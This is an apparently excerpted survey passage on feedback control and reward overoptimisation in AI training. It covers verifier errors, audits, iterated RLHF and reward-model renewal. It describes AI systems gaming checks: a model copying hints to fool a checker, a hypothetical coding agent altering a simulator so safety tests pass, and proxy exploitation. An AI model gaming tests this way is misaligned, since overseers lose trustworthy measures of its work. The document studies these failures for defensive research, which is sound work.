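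Stein also stresses that feedback of limited strength can stabilise an unstable system only near its target, as in the earlier example of a team with a fixed repair capacity. Moderators who can remove at most 4 points a day can reverse the recommender's gap only while it is below about 40. Each week of delay halves that limit, so the gap must have been below 20 when it arose if they start a week late, and below 10 if they start two weeks late.

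Stein's most serious example is the Chernobyl accident of 1986. At low power, more steam in the reactor strengthened the nuclear reaction, which produced more steam. Stein estimates that power grew at a rate of 1.5 to 2 per second in the final surge, doubling in less than half a second. The automatic controller inserted all three available banks of control rods at full speed, but they were too slow and too weak. On Stein's account, the automatic shutdown circuits could still have saved the plant shortly before this, if the operators had not disabled them.

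### When errors average out and when they do not

Some systems tolerate any fixed delay. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, consider a program that forecasts a range of values and should miss the true value at a set rate α, such as 10% of the time. The program produces each range for a nominal miss rate αₜ, which it updates after each outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

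Here errₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and γ is the size of the adjustment. A miss lowers αₜ and so widens the next range, while a hit narrows it slightly. Once αₜ falls below zero the range includes every possible value, so it cannot miss. This keeps αₜ within narrow bounds, and the misses have to average out. After T forecasts, the actual miss rate differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT),

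even if the data change in an arbitrary way. With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, this is 1.9 percentage points after 1,000 forecasts. If each outcome arrives d forecasts late, the same argument adds about d/T to the bound. A delay of 20 forecasts adds 2 points after 1,000 forecasts and 0.2 after 10,000. The cost of the delay fades with time, and there is no correction threshold corresponding to aτ = 1.

This is possible for two reasons that don't apply to the recommender. A miss counts once and does not make later misses larger, and the program always has the safe option of widening the range until it includes everything.

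The average is also the wrong measure if harm is irreversible. Suppose the recommender's gap starts at 1 and many users leave for good once it reaches 10, which takes 23 days. Since the gap may arise just after a check, the interval between checks plus the delay must be less than 23 days, even if the correction removes the whole gap. With checks every two weeks and a ten-day delay, the correction could take 24 days, which is too late. Raising the limit from 10 to 100 would allow only another 23 days.

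When late correction means permanent loss, the risk accumulates over episodes even if the average outcome looks good. If correction arrives in time in 99% of episodes, the chance of at least one permanent loss over 100 independent episodes is 63%. If random disturbances have no upper limit, even a stable system will eventually cross any fixed level. To rule out irreversible harm, designers therefore also need a limit on the disturbances or a way to stop the system before it reaches the dangerous level.

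### Whether the theorems apply to AI systems

*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) argues that control theory should be central to AI alignment because much current research consists of observations about particular models that are hard to generalise. Perrier divides the control of AI into ten layers, from physical hardware to society, and illustrates how two of them could work together. In this example, training changes a model's weights, a noisy score measures its behaviour, and standard methods then find the best estimate of the weights and the best correction.

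The score in this illustration could be a toxicity rating, which is a proxy. The mathematics shows how to keep the rating near its target, but not that a low rating means little harm. Perrier anticipates an objection from Goodhart's law and replies that the law applies to any form of optimisation, and that robust control can allow for badly specified objectives. Robust control helps only if the designers can say how wrong the objective might be, much as Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule requires a maximum angle between the proxy and the true reward.

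Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, analyse AI agents that operate a control system and can retune it, switch strategies, call on outside tools or change its goals. They show that these activities draw on the same margin of stability. In simplified form, their condition is

γ > r + βτ + (ln ν)/T.

Here γ is the rate at which deviations shrink when the agent changes nothing. Continuous adaptation reduces this rate by r, and delay reduces it by βτ. Each switch of strategy can multiply the measured deviation by up to ν, and T is the average time between switches. If γ = 0.5 per day, r = 0.2 per day, βτ = 0.1 per day and ν = 2, switches must be at least 3.5 days apart on average. Doubling the delay raises this to 6.9 days.

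Revising a system too often can make it unstable, even if each version is stable by itself. This cannot happen in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because each new proxy takes effect at once and causes no disturbance of its own. In Eslami and Yu's simulation of a small system, their stability condition required at least 1.3 seconds between switches when there was no delay, and the system became unstable when switches were less than about 1.2 seconds apart. Eslami and Yu note that their condition is sufficient but not necessary, and that its constants may be hard to establish for language models. They also study agents that operate controllers, not systems that optimise a flawed proxy.

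Proxies pose a more basic problem because nobody measures the true gap, whereas the delay equation assumes a late but accurate reading of x. Suppose half of the recommender's harm appears in user complaints and the other half, such as a slow loss of trust in accurate news, does not. Moderators who respond to complaints can remove the visible half with a suitable k, but the hidden half keeps doubling every week whatever k is, because complaints carry no information about it.

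Poor measurement undermines the guarantees of control theory more than its impossibility results. A worse measurement cannot lengthen the permitted delay or lower the number of bits required, so if an error doubles every week, the limits still hold as a best case. But the limits depend on errors growing. When deviations shrink by themselves, as in Catalini and colleagues' main equation, their growth rate a is negative, and the system is stable with any delay if the correction strength k is no greater than the size of a.

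AI systems are also nonlinear, and their designers seldom know the growth rate. Suppose the moderators believe that the gap doubles every 14 days, and their reports are 10 days old. The formula for the fastest recovery gives k = 0.06. If the gap actually doubles every 7 days, a is 0.099, and the gap grows despite the correction. Nonlinearity can also help. Users have limited time, so the excess of sensational posts must eventually level off, and the equation's prediction of unlimited growth would hold only early on. Perrier answers the objection about complexity by arguing that robust and stochastic control are designed for uncertain systems, and that even approximate models can provide useful safety bounds. That depends on someone having measured how fast errors grow, at least near the intended behaviour.

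The system under control may also affect the sensor. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) considers proxy failure an inherent risk in any goal-oriented system. In reply, *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems* (Pernu, 2024) describes it as an interaction between two adaptive controllers, in which the one that is supposed to be under control changes the signal to its own advantage. Pernu adds that whether this counts as failure depends on the observer's perspective, which designers have already chosen when they give a recommender an intended objective. The changed signal can still be a problem, because the data-rate theorem assumes that sensor and controller agree in advance on what each message means. If the recommender can influence which users complain, or what they complain about, a higher data rate may only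 bring the moderators more misleading messages.

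## What the feedback must reveal about the intended objective

Frequent, strong feedback can still fail if it repeats the proxy's mistakes. Moderators who judge a recommender by its clicks will approve whatever attracts clicks, however often they review it. The data-rate theorem gives the number of bits that feedback must carry about a growing error, but designers who cannot measure the intended objective also need to know where those bits could come from. Automatic checkers are convenient to study because each answer is either correct or incorrect, and the checker either accepts or rejects it.

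### When the wrong share grows

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which means training against automatic checkers. Their checker never changes, and it accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. Let p be the probability that it accepts an answer, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Training rewards acceptance, so p is the proxy. The intended objective is the probability that an answer is correct, which is p(1 − q).

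Moya and colleagues idealise training as a smooth climb along the exact gradient of p, so p never falls. Correctness falls whenever

p·q′ > (1 − q)·p′,

where a prime marks the rate of change. The left side is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift towards errors, and the right side is the correctness gained because the checker accepts more answers overall.

Whether q grows depends on how the model's parameters tie the different kinds of answer together. For each kind, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, which is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that kind more likely. With subscripts C for correct answers, E for accepted errors and N for rejected answers, the wrong share grows exactly when

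(s_E − s_C)·(s_C − s_N) + q|s_E − s_C|² > 0.

The first term, leakage, is positive if the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct answers. For example, learning to write code that runs without crashing might help a model print the expected outputs more than it helps the model solve the problem. The second term, which Moya and colleagues call hack bias, is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the training signal in proportion to their share, so training reinforces them more strongly when they are more common. Negative leakage counteracts hack bias and can outweigh it.

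In one simulation, each answer has a few numerical features, two of which matter. Those two average (1, −1) for correct answers, (1, 1) for accepted errors and (0, −0.5) for rejected answers. At the start, leakage is −1 and hack bias is 4q, so the wrong share q grows if it starts above 0.25 and shrinks if it starts below. If the checker initially accepts two thirds of answers, the starting rates per unit of training time are as follows.

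| Initial wrong share | Leakage + hack bias | Correctness gained from rising acceptance | Correctness lost to the shift | Correctness during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.048 | −0.008 | rose throughout |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.035 | 0.006 | rose, then fell |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.037 | fell throughout |

Acceptance rose in all three cases. The middle case is the most deceptive, because early checks would have found that training was working.

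Rejected answers also affect the outcome, although they earn no reward. Moya and colleagues started the wrong share at 0.3 and changed only the second feature of the rejected answers. Lowering that feature's average from −0.5 to −1.5 raised leakage to +1, and correctness rose briefly before starting to fall. Raising the average from −0.5 to 0.5 lowered leakage to −3, and correctness rose throughout. Two systems with the same initial acceptance and wrong share can therefore have very different outcomes.

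### Why the training record is not enough

Moya and colleagues prove that analysis of the training run, however careful, cannot in general reveal the errors, even if the record includes every prompt, answer, verdict, parameter value and gradient.

Suppose a checker looks only at the last two digits of a twelve-digit answer. The first developer needs only those two digits, so every answer the checker accepts is correct, while a second developer needs all twelve. If both start from the same model and use the same training procedure, their training records have the same distribution, because nothing in the training depends on which answers are correct. Any monitor that relies on the record alone therefore raises alarms equally often for both developers, so its detection rate for the second equals its false-alarm rate for the first (Proposition 4.1).

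Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong does not help a monitor identify which ones. If a definition of correctness makes some accepted answers right and others wrong, reversing it for all accepted answers gives a second definition that fits the checker's verdicts equally well. A monitor that labels any given accepted answer from the record will therefore be wrong at least half the time under one of the two definitions (Proposition 4.2).

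Moya and colleagues use "selective control" to mean making accepted errors less likely without making correct answers less likely. This does not necessarily require designers to identify each error, but Proposition 4.3 shows that no controller can guarantee it using only the record. The controller would make the same changes under both definitions, even though the answers it should suppress under one are those it should preserve under the other.

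Penalties that use no information about correctness have the same limitation. If a model has diverged from its starting point by K nats, the probability of an accepted error has changed by at most √(K/2), so a divergence of 0.02 nats allows a change of up to 10 percentage points in either direction. If training has improved the model's balance between two accepted answers, a penalty that pulls the model back towards its starting balance can increase errors.

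These propositions rule out a guarantee across every possible definition of correctness, but a monitor may still work well on a particular task. The reversed definition is often absurd. In the twelve-digit example, it would count an answer as correct only if one of the first ten digits was wrong. Anyone who has read the instructions can exclude that definition, and a program that recognises hard-coded test outputs can exclude similar ones for code. But this knowledge about the task does not come from the checker's verdicts, and more verdicts would not add to it, so designers should judge a monitor by what it can learn about correctness from other sources.

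### How audits correct the training

Audits are one such source. Moya and colleagues design a correction in which the training program computes the parameter change that would reduce the likelihood of the errors auditors have found, then adds it to the ordinary training step with strength λ.

This simple version can also suppress correct answers, because the same parameters produce them. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the correction that would change how fast acceptance grows, leaving the projected audit correction. Since this correction leaves the growth of p unchanged at that moment, any probability it takes from accepted errors must go to correct answers.

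Let g be the gradient of acceptance, h the gradient of the probability of accepted errors, and h⊥ the part of h at right angles to g. If the audits cover all the errors the system produces, accepted errors become less likely when

λ|h⊥|² > h·g.

For example, if |h⊥|² = 0.04 and h·g = 0.1, λ must exceed 2.5. A weaker correction may still reduce the wrong share q, because correct answers can increase faster than errors when both increase.

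Theorem 5.1 also limits the wrong share over time:

q(t) ≤ q(0)e^(−λκt) + (D/(4λκ))(1 − e^(−λκt)).

D is an upper limit on how fast the checker's rewards raise the log-odds that an accepted answer is wrong. The constant κ measures the audits' leverage, and the theorem requires |h⊥|²/p to be at least κq throughout. The first term on the right decays, while the second approaches D/(4λκ), which is 0.1 when D = 2 and λκ = 5. With these values, if half the accepted answers are wrong at the start, the upper limit on q falls to 0.25 by t = 0.2 and to 0.10 by t = 1.

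This bound has the form of the balance equation with a constant push v = D/4, a correction strength k = λκ and no self-reinforcement. It is a loose bound, because the push is really at most q(1 − q)D, and the proof replaces q(1 − q) with its largest value, 1/4. Keeping the exact expression gives

q′ ≤ q((1 − q)D − λκ).

D now acts as a self-reinforcing growth rate, and the wrong share shrinks towards zero if λκ exceeds D. In the example, the share would shrink at a rate of at least 3, so the 10% residual would disappear.

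The condition on κ is hard to maintain as errors become rare. The correction acts through the errors that the system still makes, so h shrinks along with them. If acceptance and the directions s stay the same, the largest κ that satisfies the condition is proportional to q, so it falls to a tenth of its initial value when the wrong share does. Designers can compensate by increasing λ as errors become rarer, provided that they still find enough errors to tell which direction the correction should take.

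Auditors also do not need to check every accepted answer. If they check each one with probability ρ, the training program can count each error they find 1/ρ times. The estimated correction is then right on average, though it becomes noisier as ρ falls. The guarantee does not cover errors that the auditors have no chance of selecting.

### A test on a small language model

Moya and colleagues tested the correction on Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters. Each prompt gave six digits and a rule for replacing each digit with two others, so the correct answer had twelve digits. The checker tested only the last two. The prompt also contained a hint with those two digits right but at least one mistake in the first ten, so the checker accepted a wrong answer when the model copied the hint.

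Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that the checker would reject. They then trained it for 20 rounds of 16 answers each, with five random seeds. The table gives average results on new combinations of digits and rules.

| Training method | Accepted answers audited | Acceptance | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
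| Before reinforcement learning | none | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| Ordinary training | none | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Projected correction | all | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction | half | 99.1% | 93.9% |
| Projected correction | a quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| Unprojected correction | all | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| Unprojected correction | half | 99.1% | 97.2% |
| Unprojected correction | a quarter | 99.5% | 96.1% |

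Ordinary training caused severe overoptimisation in all five runs. Acceptance ended near 99% with every training method, so the proxy score did not show whether a model was almost always right or almost always wrong.

Auditing a quarter of accepted answers took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with about 293 for full auditing. The half-audited runs did slightly worse than the quarter-audited ones, but correctness varied by 2 to 5 percentage points between seeds, so little can be concluded from the order. The projection helped only with speed. After five rounds of full auditing, correctness on a separate set of prompts was 85% with the projection and 66% without it, but final correctness was at least as high without it. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for auditing than for this particular way of using the audits.

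The task was unusually favourable to auditing. Because the researchers had taught the model to copy the hint, accepted errors made up 39% of its answers at the start, and even a few audits found many of them. If only 1% of answers were accepted errors, auditing a quarter of the 320 answers in a run would find fewer than one on average. The errors also shared a cause, so suppressing some copied hints could suppress the rest, whereas errors in a large program may have dozens of unrelated causes.

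The audits were also always accurate. Occasional random mistakes by auditors would mostly add noise, but an auditor who regularly approves the same errors as the checker does not correct them. The theory also assumes that the checker never rejects a correct answer. If it sometimes does, total correctness can fall even while accepted errors become rarer. Both the theory and the experiment hold the checker fixed, so they do not cover cases where developers add tests or retrain a reward model during training.

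### Feedback that is biased on some cases

Audits take resources, so it would help to know where to direct them. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025), a working paper, considers human feedback that is biased on a fraction α of cases. A learner receives cases at random and may ask which of two actions is better. The two possible objectives differ only on the biased cases. On these cases the probability of each label differs from one half by ε, and on all other cases the labels are no better than coin tosses. Choosing the policy for the wrong objective results in a loss of γ.

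However the learner chooses its queries, its expected loss under the less favourable objective is at least

(γ/4)·exp(−nα·4ε·artanh(2ε)),

where n is the query budget, or more exactly the number of cases about which the learner may ask. The exponent contains α because only the biased cases provide any information about which objective is right. Each label on such a case provides about 8ε² nats when ε is small, so halving the lean makes a label about a quarter as informative.

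Now suppose that someone can tell the learner which cases belong to the biased subset. Gaikwad shows that it can reduce its expected loss to η with at most

(1/(2αε²))·log(γ/η)

queries on average. It waits for a flagged case, asks for a label, and after enough labels goes with the majority.

With α = 0.05, ε = 0.1, γ = 1 and a target loss of η = 0.01, the lower bound requires at least 794 cases, and the procedure with flags uses about 4,600. Both numbers grow as 1/(αε²) when ε is small and differ by a constant factor of about six, so knowing the subset does not greatly reduce the number of cases that have to arrive.

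Flagging the biased subset reduces the number of labels the learner needs. Of the 4,600 cases, only about 230 are in the subset, and the learner can ignore the rest. If it could not identify the subset and gave every label equal weight, the same method would need about 92,000 labels, because the random answers would obscure the few useful ones. Flags that catch only half of the biased cases are still useful. The learner has to wait for twice as many cases but needs no more labels from the subset.

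Gaikwad's definition of bias does not fit the proof of the upper bound. Suppose action A is better under the first objective and action B under the second. By the paper's definition, labels favour the better action with probability 1/2 + ε under the first objective and 1/2 − ε under the second. With ε = 0.1, people would choose A 60% of the time under either objective, so no number of labels could reveal which objective was right, even if the learner knew the subset. The proof needs labels that lean towards A under one objective and towards B under the other.

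The upper bound therefore applies to feedback that is weak but not systematically misleading. If feedback is consistently misleading, the learner must also determine the direction of the bias, for example by having a more reliable judge audit some of the flagged cases. The same problem arises in Proposition 4.3, where the verdicts fit two opposite definitions of correctness equally well.

Optimisation can also make the biased cases more common. Gaikwad describes a system that reweights cases in proportion to e^(λr), where r is the proxy score and λ is now the strength of optimisation. If biased cases start at 5% and score one point higher than the others, they make up 51% at λ = 3. An estimate of α made before training can therefore be far too low afterwards. Gaikwad proposes simulations to test these predictions but reports no results from them.

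### How many bits a capable optimiser needs

Designers need to answer only one yes-or-no question to choose between two candidate objectives, but many more to specify an objective from scratch. The bound of Marklund and colleagues, which required at least 2.3 million bits in the earlier example, is the product of two factors.

The first is roughly the information needed to identify one acceptable outcome. If V is the required performance and B is roughly what the system would achieve by pursuing an arbitrary goal, this factor is

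V log₂(V/B) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − B)).

It comes to 2.3 bits for V = 0.5 and B = 0.01. (B includes half a standard deviation to allow for variation in that performance.)

The second factor arises because the designers do not know which outcomes the system will be able to bring about. Naming one good outcome is useless if it is impossible, so they need a list of alternatives. If each outcome has a one in a million chance of being attainable, the system has to go through about a million acceptable outcomes on average before it finds one it can reach, which multiplies the 2.3 bits by a million.

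Marklund and colleagues measure information as the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. This quantity cannot exceed the length of the message from which the system builds its proxy. The limit therefore applies to rewards written as code, models fitted to human choices, and written principles. More efficient training cannot overcome it, because processing a message cannot add information about what the designers want.

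The illustrative number is not prohibitive, since 2.3 million bits is less than 300 kilobytes. But Marklund and colleagues consider a much larger case, in which a coding agent maintains a company's software and an outcome is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs. Describing one such outcome might take terabytes, and the list might contain millions or billions of outcomes.

This argument depends on how much the system can learn about one outcome from another. In the version of the theorem that groups outcomes sharing a value, the bound depends on the chance of reaching a group. If the system can reach any given group half the time, the bound in the example drops from 2.3 million bits to fewer than 5. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping will probably not help this much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. That is plausible if groups contain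 only near-identical histories, but less so if people care about a few broad features that can occur in almost any future, such as whether the software keeps working.

### Why a weak optimiser can use a poor proxy

The information requirement applies to a system that can find the highest-scoring outcome anywhere. According to Marklund and colleagues, a system that acts without knowing anything about the world or its designers' wishes is mostly harmless (an untrained robot, for example, just falls over), while one that knows the world very well but pursues an arbitrary goal can do great damage. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold set between the performance levels of these two systems.

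For example, a coding agent that does nothing leaves an electricity grid unchanged, and one that edits code at random would struggle to get any change accepted. But suppose a capable agent is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so it might loosen the limits that trigger them and then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass, both of which require competence.

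A small example shows why the strength of optimisation matters. Suppose a system has a million possible plans. Of these, 990,000 lead to ten ordinary outcomes, with 99,000 plans leading to each. Five of these outcomes are worth 0.4 and five are worth 0.6. Each of the other 10,000 plans leads to a different bizarre outcome worth nothing. The system uses a poor proxy. When two ordinary outcomes differ in value, the proxy ranks the better one higher only 60% of the time, and it scores bizarre outcomes at random over the same range as ordinary ones.

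A plan chosen at random is worth 0.495 on average. If the system draws two plans and takes the one with the higher proxy score, the average rises to about 0.505, because both plans are usually ordinary and the proxy is slightly informative about ordinary plans. If it searches all million plans, the expected value drops close to zero. Few plans lead to bizarre outcomes, but nearly all of the 10,010 different outcomes are bizarre, so the one with the highest proxy score is nearly always bizarre.

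Some proxies with very little information still help a weak enough optimiser, a general result that Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' law. It requires only that behaviours that seem equally good in advance sometimes differ in their true value. In the proof, the proxy is a faint copy of the true reward with noise added. The first small amount of optimisation then improves performance in proportion to how much the true value varies among the starting behaviours.

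Designers cannot use the law to work out how much optimisation is safe, so they would still need one of the earlier rules for stopping. To avoid sacrificing capability, Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the objective as the system acts. Designers would respond to what they see, and the system would ask about outcomes it is unsure of. The theorems cover objectives that designers fix in advance and do not establish when continual updating would avoid catastrophe.

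### What counts as information

The three papers count different things, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

| Work | What counts as information | Amount in the example | Link between cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moya and colleagues | accurate verdicts on accepted answers, from outside the checker | 72 audits | the model carries corrections over to similar answers |
| Gaikwad | labels that differ depending on which objective is right | 230 labels | all biased cases bear on the same question |
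| Marklund and colleagues | anything in the proxy that reduces uncertainty about the true reward | 2.3 million bits | none between outcomes |

The last column explains much of the difference. The 72 audits supplied at most 72 bits of information, one per audit. That was enough because the model already had most of what it needed to do the task, and the audits only had to favour working through the digits over copying the hint. Marklund and colleagues start from the opposite extreme, in which a judgement about one outcome gives no information about any other. Real tasks lie in between, and the amount of feedback they need depends on how far each correction generalises.

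Designers can measure this by leaving some kinds of error out of the audits and checking whether those errors also become rarer. Moya and colleagues did something similar in a simulation with a small neural network, where the auditors checked only a fixed set of answers. Accepted errors remained common when the set was small, but larger sets reduced them to nearly zero, including errors nobody had audited. The features in that simulation separated correct answers from errors quite cleanly. For code or written arguments, designers would have to repeat the test for each new kind of error, since a correction that teaches a model to stop copying hints may not affect its other ways of passing the checks.

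## Training experiments in which the evaluator is renewed

In Moya and colleagues' experiment, audits corrected the training while the checker stayed the same. As the system's outputs change, developers can also change the evaluator by retraining the reward model or adding penalties. Several experiments compare this with leaving the evaluator fixed.

### Why a fixed evaluator goes out of date

Developers build a reward model from people's comparisons of a system's outputs. As training moves the system's outputs away from the ones people compared, the reward model has to extrapolate, and training favours outputs that it overrates. Fresh labels on the current outputs give the reward model data on them, so it has to extrapolate less.

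Suppose an answer of z hundred words has a quality of 10z − z², so the best answers have 500 words and a quality of 25. If the system starts with answers of about 100 words, raters prefer the slightly longer ones, and a straight-line reward model fitted to their choices adds 8 points for each extra 100 words. Training might then lengthen the answers to 1,000 words, where the reward model predicts a quality of 81 and the true quality is 0. New comparisons at that length would show that each extra 100 words lowers quality by 10 points, so training with a renewed reward model would shorten the answers.

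Renewal finds the right length only if the length does not change too much between updates. If each round changes it by at most 200 words, the answers go from 100 to 300 to 500 words and stay there. If each round changes it by 900 words and the reward model uses only the newest comparisons, the answers swing between 100 and 1,000 words indefinitely. Keeping the old comparisons stops the swings. An extra 100 words adds 8 points at a length of 100 words and subtracts 10 at 1,000, and a straight line between those values crosses zero at 500 words.

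In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of movement in a model that generates short videos. Their reward model scores the generator's internal, still noisy representation of a video, which takes less computation than producing the finished frames. After training the generator against a fixed reward model, they compared real and generated videos using the numerical features that the reward model uses to compute its score. Only 1.3% of a video's nearest neighbours came from the other group, so the generator had moved to a region with almost no real videos. Although the quality of the generated videos had fallen, they scored 0.82 on average, compared with 0.55 for real ones.

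### Early experiments with games and text

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from comparisons of short clips. They normally collected comparisons throughout training, and performance was poor when they collected them all at the start. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies. The labels in this test came from the tasks' own rewards, so human raters' mistakes did not affect the result.

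In *Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) froze reward models at the end of successful training and trained new players against them from scratch. In some games, the predicted reward rose while the actual score stayed low. A reward model that worked well for training one player could therefore fail for another that explored the game differently.

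In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues compared language models fine-tuned on human labels collected beforehand with models whose labels were collected during training. Collecting labels during training gave the best results on summarisation but made little difference on simpler tasks of continuing a text in a given style. Continuous collection also complicated their software and quality control, so they recommended collecting labels in batches.

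In one of their runs, a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, so training sought the lowest possible ratings. The change also reversed the sign of the penalty for drifting from the original model, which kept the text fluent. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. More frequent labels would not have helped, because accurate labels were pushing the model the wrong way. Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting any labeller stop training, much as any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord to stop production.

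### What to carry over between rounds

Iterated RLHF collects labels in batches. It repeats the whole RLHF procedure in rounds, each starting with comparisons of the current language model's answers. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with instructions from AlpacaFarm, a framework that simulates human feedback. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger reward model supplied the labels in place of human raters. It had 7 billion parameters, the language model had 410 million, and most of the proxy reward models had 70 million. Each round used 1,000 new comparisons and 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

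In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the language model had diverged by more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at such divergences, provided that every round restarted from the original model. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but improvements became small after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Average scores showed only part of the problem. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores and found that they became less similar again at high divergence in every round, most quickly in the first.

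Developers who collect new comparisons have to decide whether to keep using the old ones. Wolf and colleagues fitted the reward model to the newest 1,000 comparisons, to 1,000 sampled from all rounds, or to all those collected so far, which came to 4,000 by the last round. Using all of them worked best, especially at divergences of 50 to 200 nats, and the mixed sample did slightly better than the newest comparisons alone.

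The runs that used only the newest comparisons give the best evidence on whether freshness matters. Their last reward model was trained on no more labels than the first, but training against it did not end in collapse, so the source of the comparisons mattered as well as their number. Keeping all the comparisons may have helped further mainly because there were more of them. The main experiments cannot rule this out, because they do not include a one-round run with 4,000 comparisons of the original model's answers.

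Combining old reward models requires no retraining on old data, but with 70 million parameters it was hardly better than using the latest one alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores of all the reward models, or taking the lowest, came close to the results from keeping all the data.

The choice of starting point for each round made a larger difference. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable. When each round continued from the previous round's model, the model overoptimised again in the second round. Its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the new comparisons included its own answers. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety from long training. A model that gives nearly the same answer every time produces few alternatives for a better reward model to reinforce.

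As a compromise, they also tried starting each round from a weighted average of the previous round's starting and final parameters. These runs improved steadily on average, but the most overoptimised ones did not recover.

Correcting the evaluator and repairing the system are thus separate tasks. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a new proxy redirects the system completely, so renewal does both. In these experiments, however, the damage remained under a better reward model unless the developers also restored an earlier version of the language model. Restoring it each round discards what the model learned in the previous one. Whether continued training fails may depend on how long the rounds are, since a model stopped before it overoptimised would have had no damage to recover from. Wolf and colleagues recommend early stopping for developers who do not restart from the original model.

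### Where to collect new comparisons

Labelling the system's current outputs reveals what is wrong with them but may not reveal that something better exists. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* addresses this by comparing the system with a reference policy, which may be no more than an imitation of a few human demonstrations. The method begins with a reward function that a person has written and learns a correction g, so that the system optimises

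corrected reward = original proxy + g.

In each round, the training program optimises a policy for the corrected reward. Raters compare that policy's runs with runs of the reference policy, and the program refits g to all the comparisons collected so far. In three of the four test environments, every round also restarts from the reference policy. Keeping the old data while resetting the system is the combination that worked best for Wolf and colleagues.

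The fitting procedure can usually satisfy a comparison by raising the reward of the better run or lowering that of the worse one. It favours lowering the worse run's reward, because exploitable proxies usually reward something too highly. When the original proxy already ranks two runs correctly, the procedure discourages changes to either run's reward. With an ordinary fitting procedure, performance was lower and much less stable in all four environments, because the corrected reward gave too much credit to whatever the reference policy did.

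A well-chosen comparison can replace hundreds of random ones. Suppose there are 1,000 options. The proxy ranks a bad option first and the best option second, and the reference policy chooses a mediocre option that is better than the bad one. A single comparison between the bad option and the mediocre one lowers the bad option's reward, which moves the best option to the top. If raters compared random pairs instead, they would need 500 comparisons on average to get one that included the bad option.

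The method can also stop too early. If the option that moves to the top is better than the reference but not the best, the next comparison agrees with the proxy and leads to no further correction. The guarantee for the version tested does not rule this out. Under idealised conditions, including noise-free preferences, it ensures only that a policy that no longer changes between rounds is at least as good as the reference policy.

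A variant with extra exploration has a stronger guarantee. Its regret, the total shortfall from the best policy over T rounds, grows roughly as √T, so halving the average shortfall per round takes about four times as many rounds. The proof assumes that the true reward of a run is a linear function of known features. It does not cover the experiments, which omitted the extra exploration because finding the most informative pair of policies is intractable in large environments.

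The number of comparisons per round was 361 for traffic control and for a small grid world, 1,521 for insulin dosing and 6,241 for pandemic policy. The method takes k runs from each of two policies and compares every run from one with every run from the other, which gives k² comparisons. The 6,241 comparisons for pandemic policy therefore come from only 158 runs and contain much less independent information than the same number of comparisons between separate runs would. After two corrections, the method outperformed every alternative in three environments and, in traffic control, tied with a method that learned the reward from scratch. Simulated raters supplied all the labels, and the results are averages over only three random seeds.

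Some of the alternatives also renewed their reward functions with fresh comparisons but still failed. In the grid world, a robot should water every tomato plant, but the proxy also gives credit for visiting a sprinkler that makes the plants look watered. After 1,800 comparisons, a reward model learned from scratch gave credit for standing on any tomato square, so the robot stayed on one. Another method corrected the proxy using only runs of the current policy, all of which headed for the sprinkler. Runs that passed more plants on the way won their comparisons, so the correction raised the reward of those squares. As a result, the robot never explored the rest of the grid, and more comparisons of the same kind would only have reinforced the mistake.

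### Renewing a checker of mathematical answers

Both of these experiments used simulated comparisons in place of human judgement. Other methods renew the evaluator using a checking program or another model, so they can update it at every training step without waiting for human judgements. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) did this for mathematics problems. Its 1.5-billion-parameter reward model takes the problem, a reference answer and the system's answer as input, and scores whether the system's answer is correct.

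They also had a program that checks answers by fixed rules. On a test set, 96% of the answers it accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of the correct answers because many were in formats it could not read. Cooper therefore uses the reward model to score answers and the program to keep the reward model up to date. At each step, the method selects an answer that the program accepts, has a second language model rewrite it to reach a wrong result, and trains the reward model to score the original higher than the rewrite.

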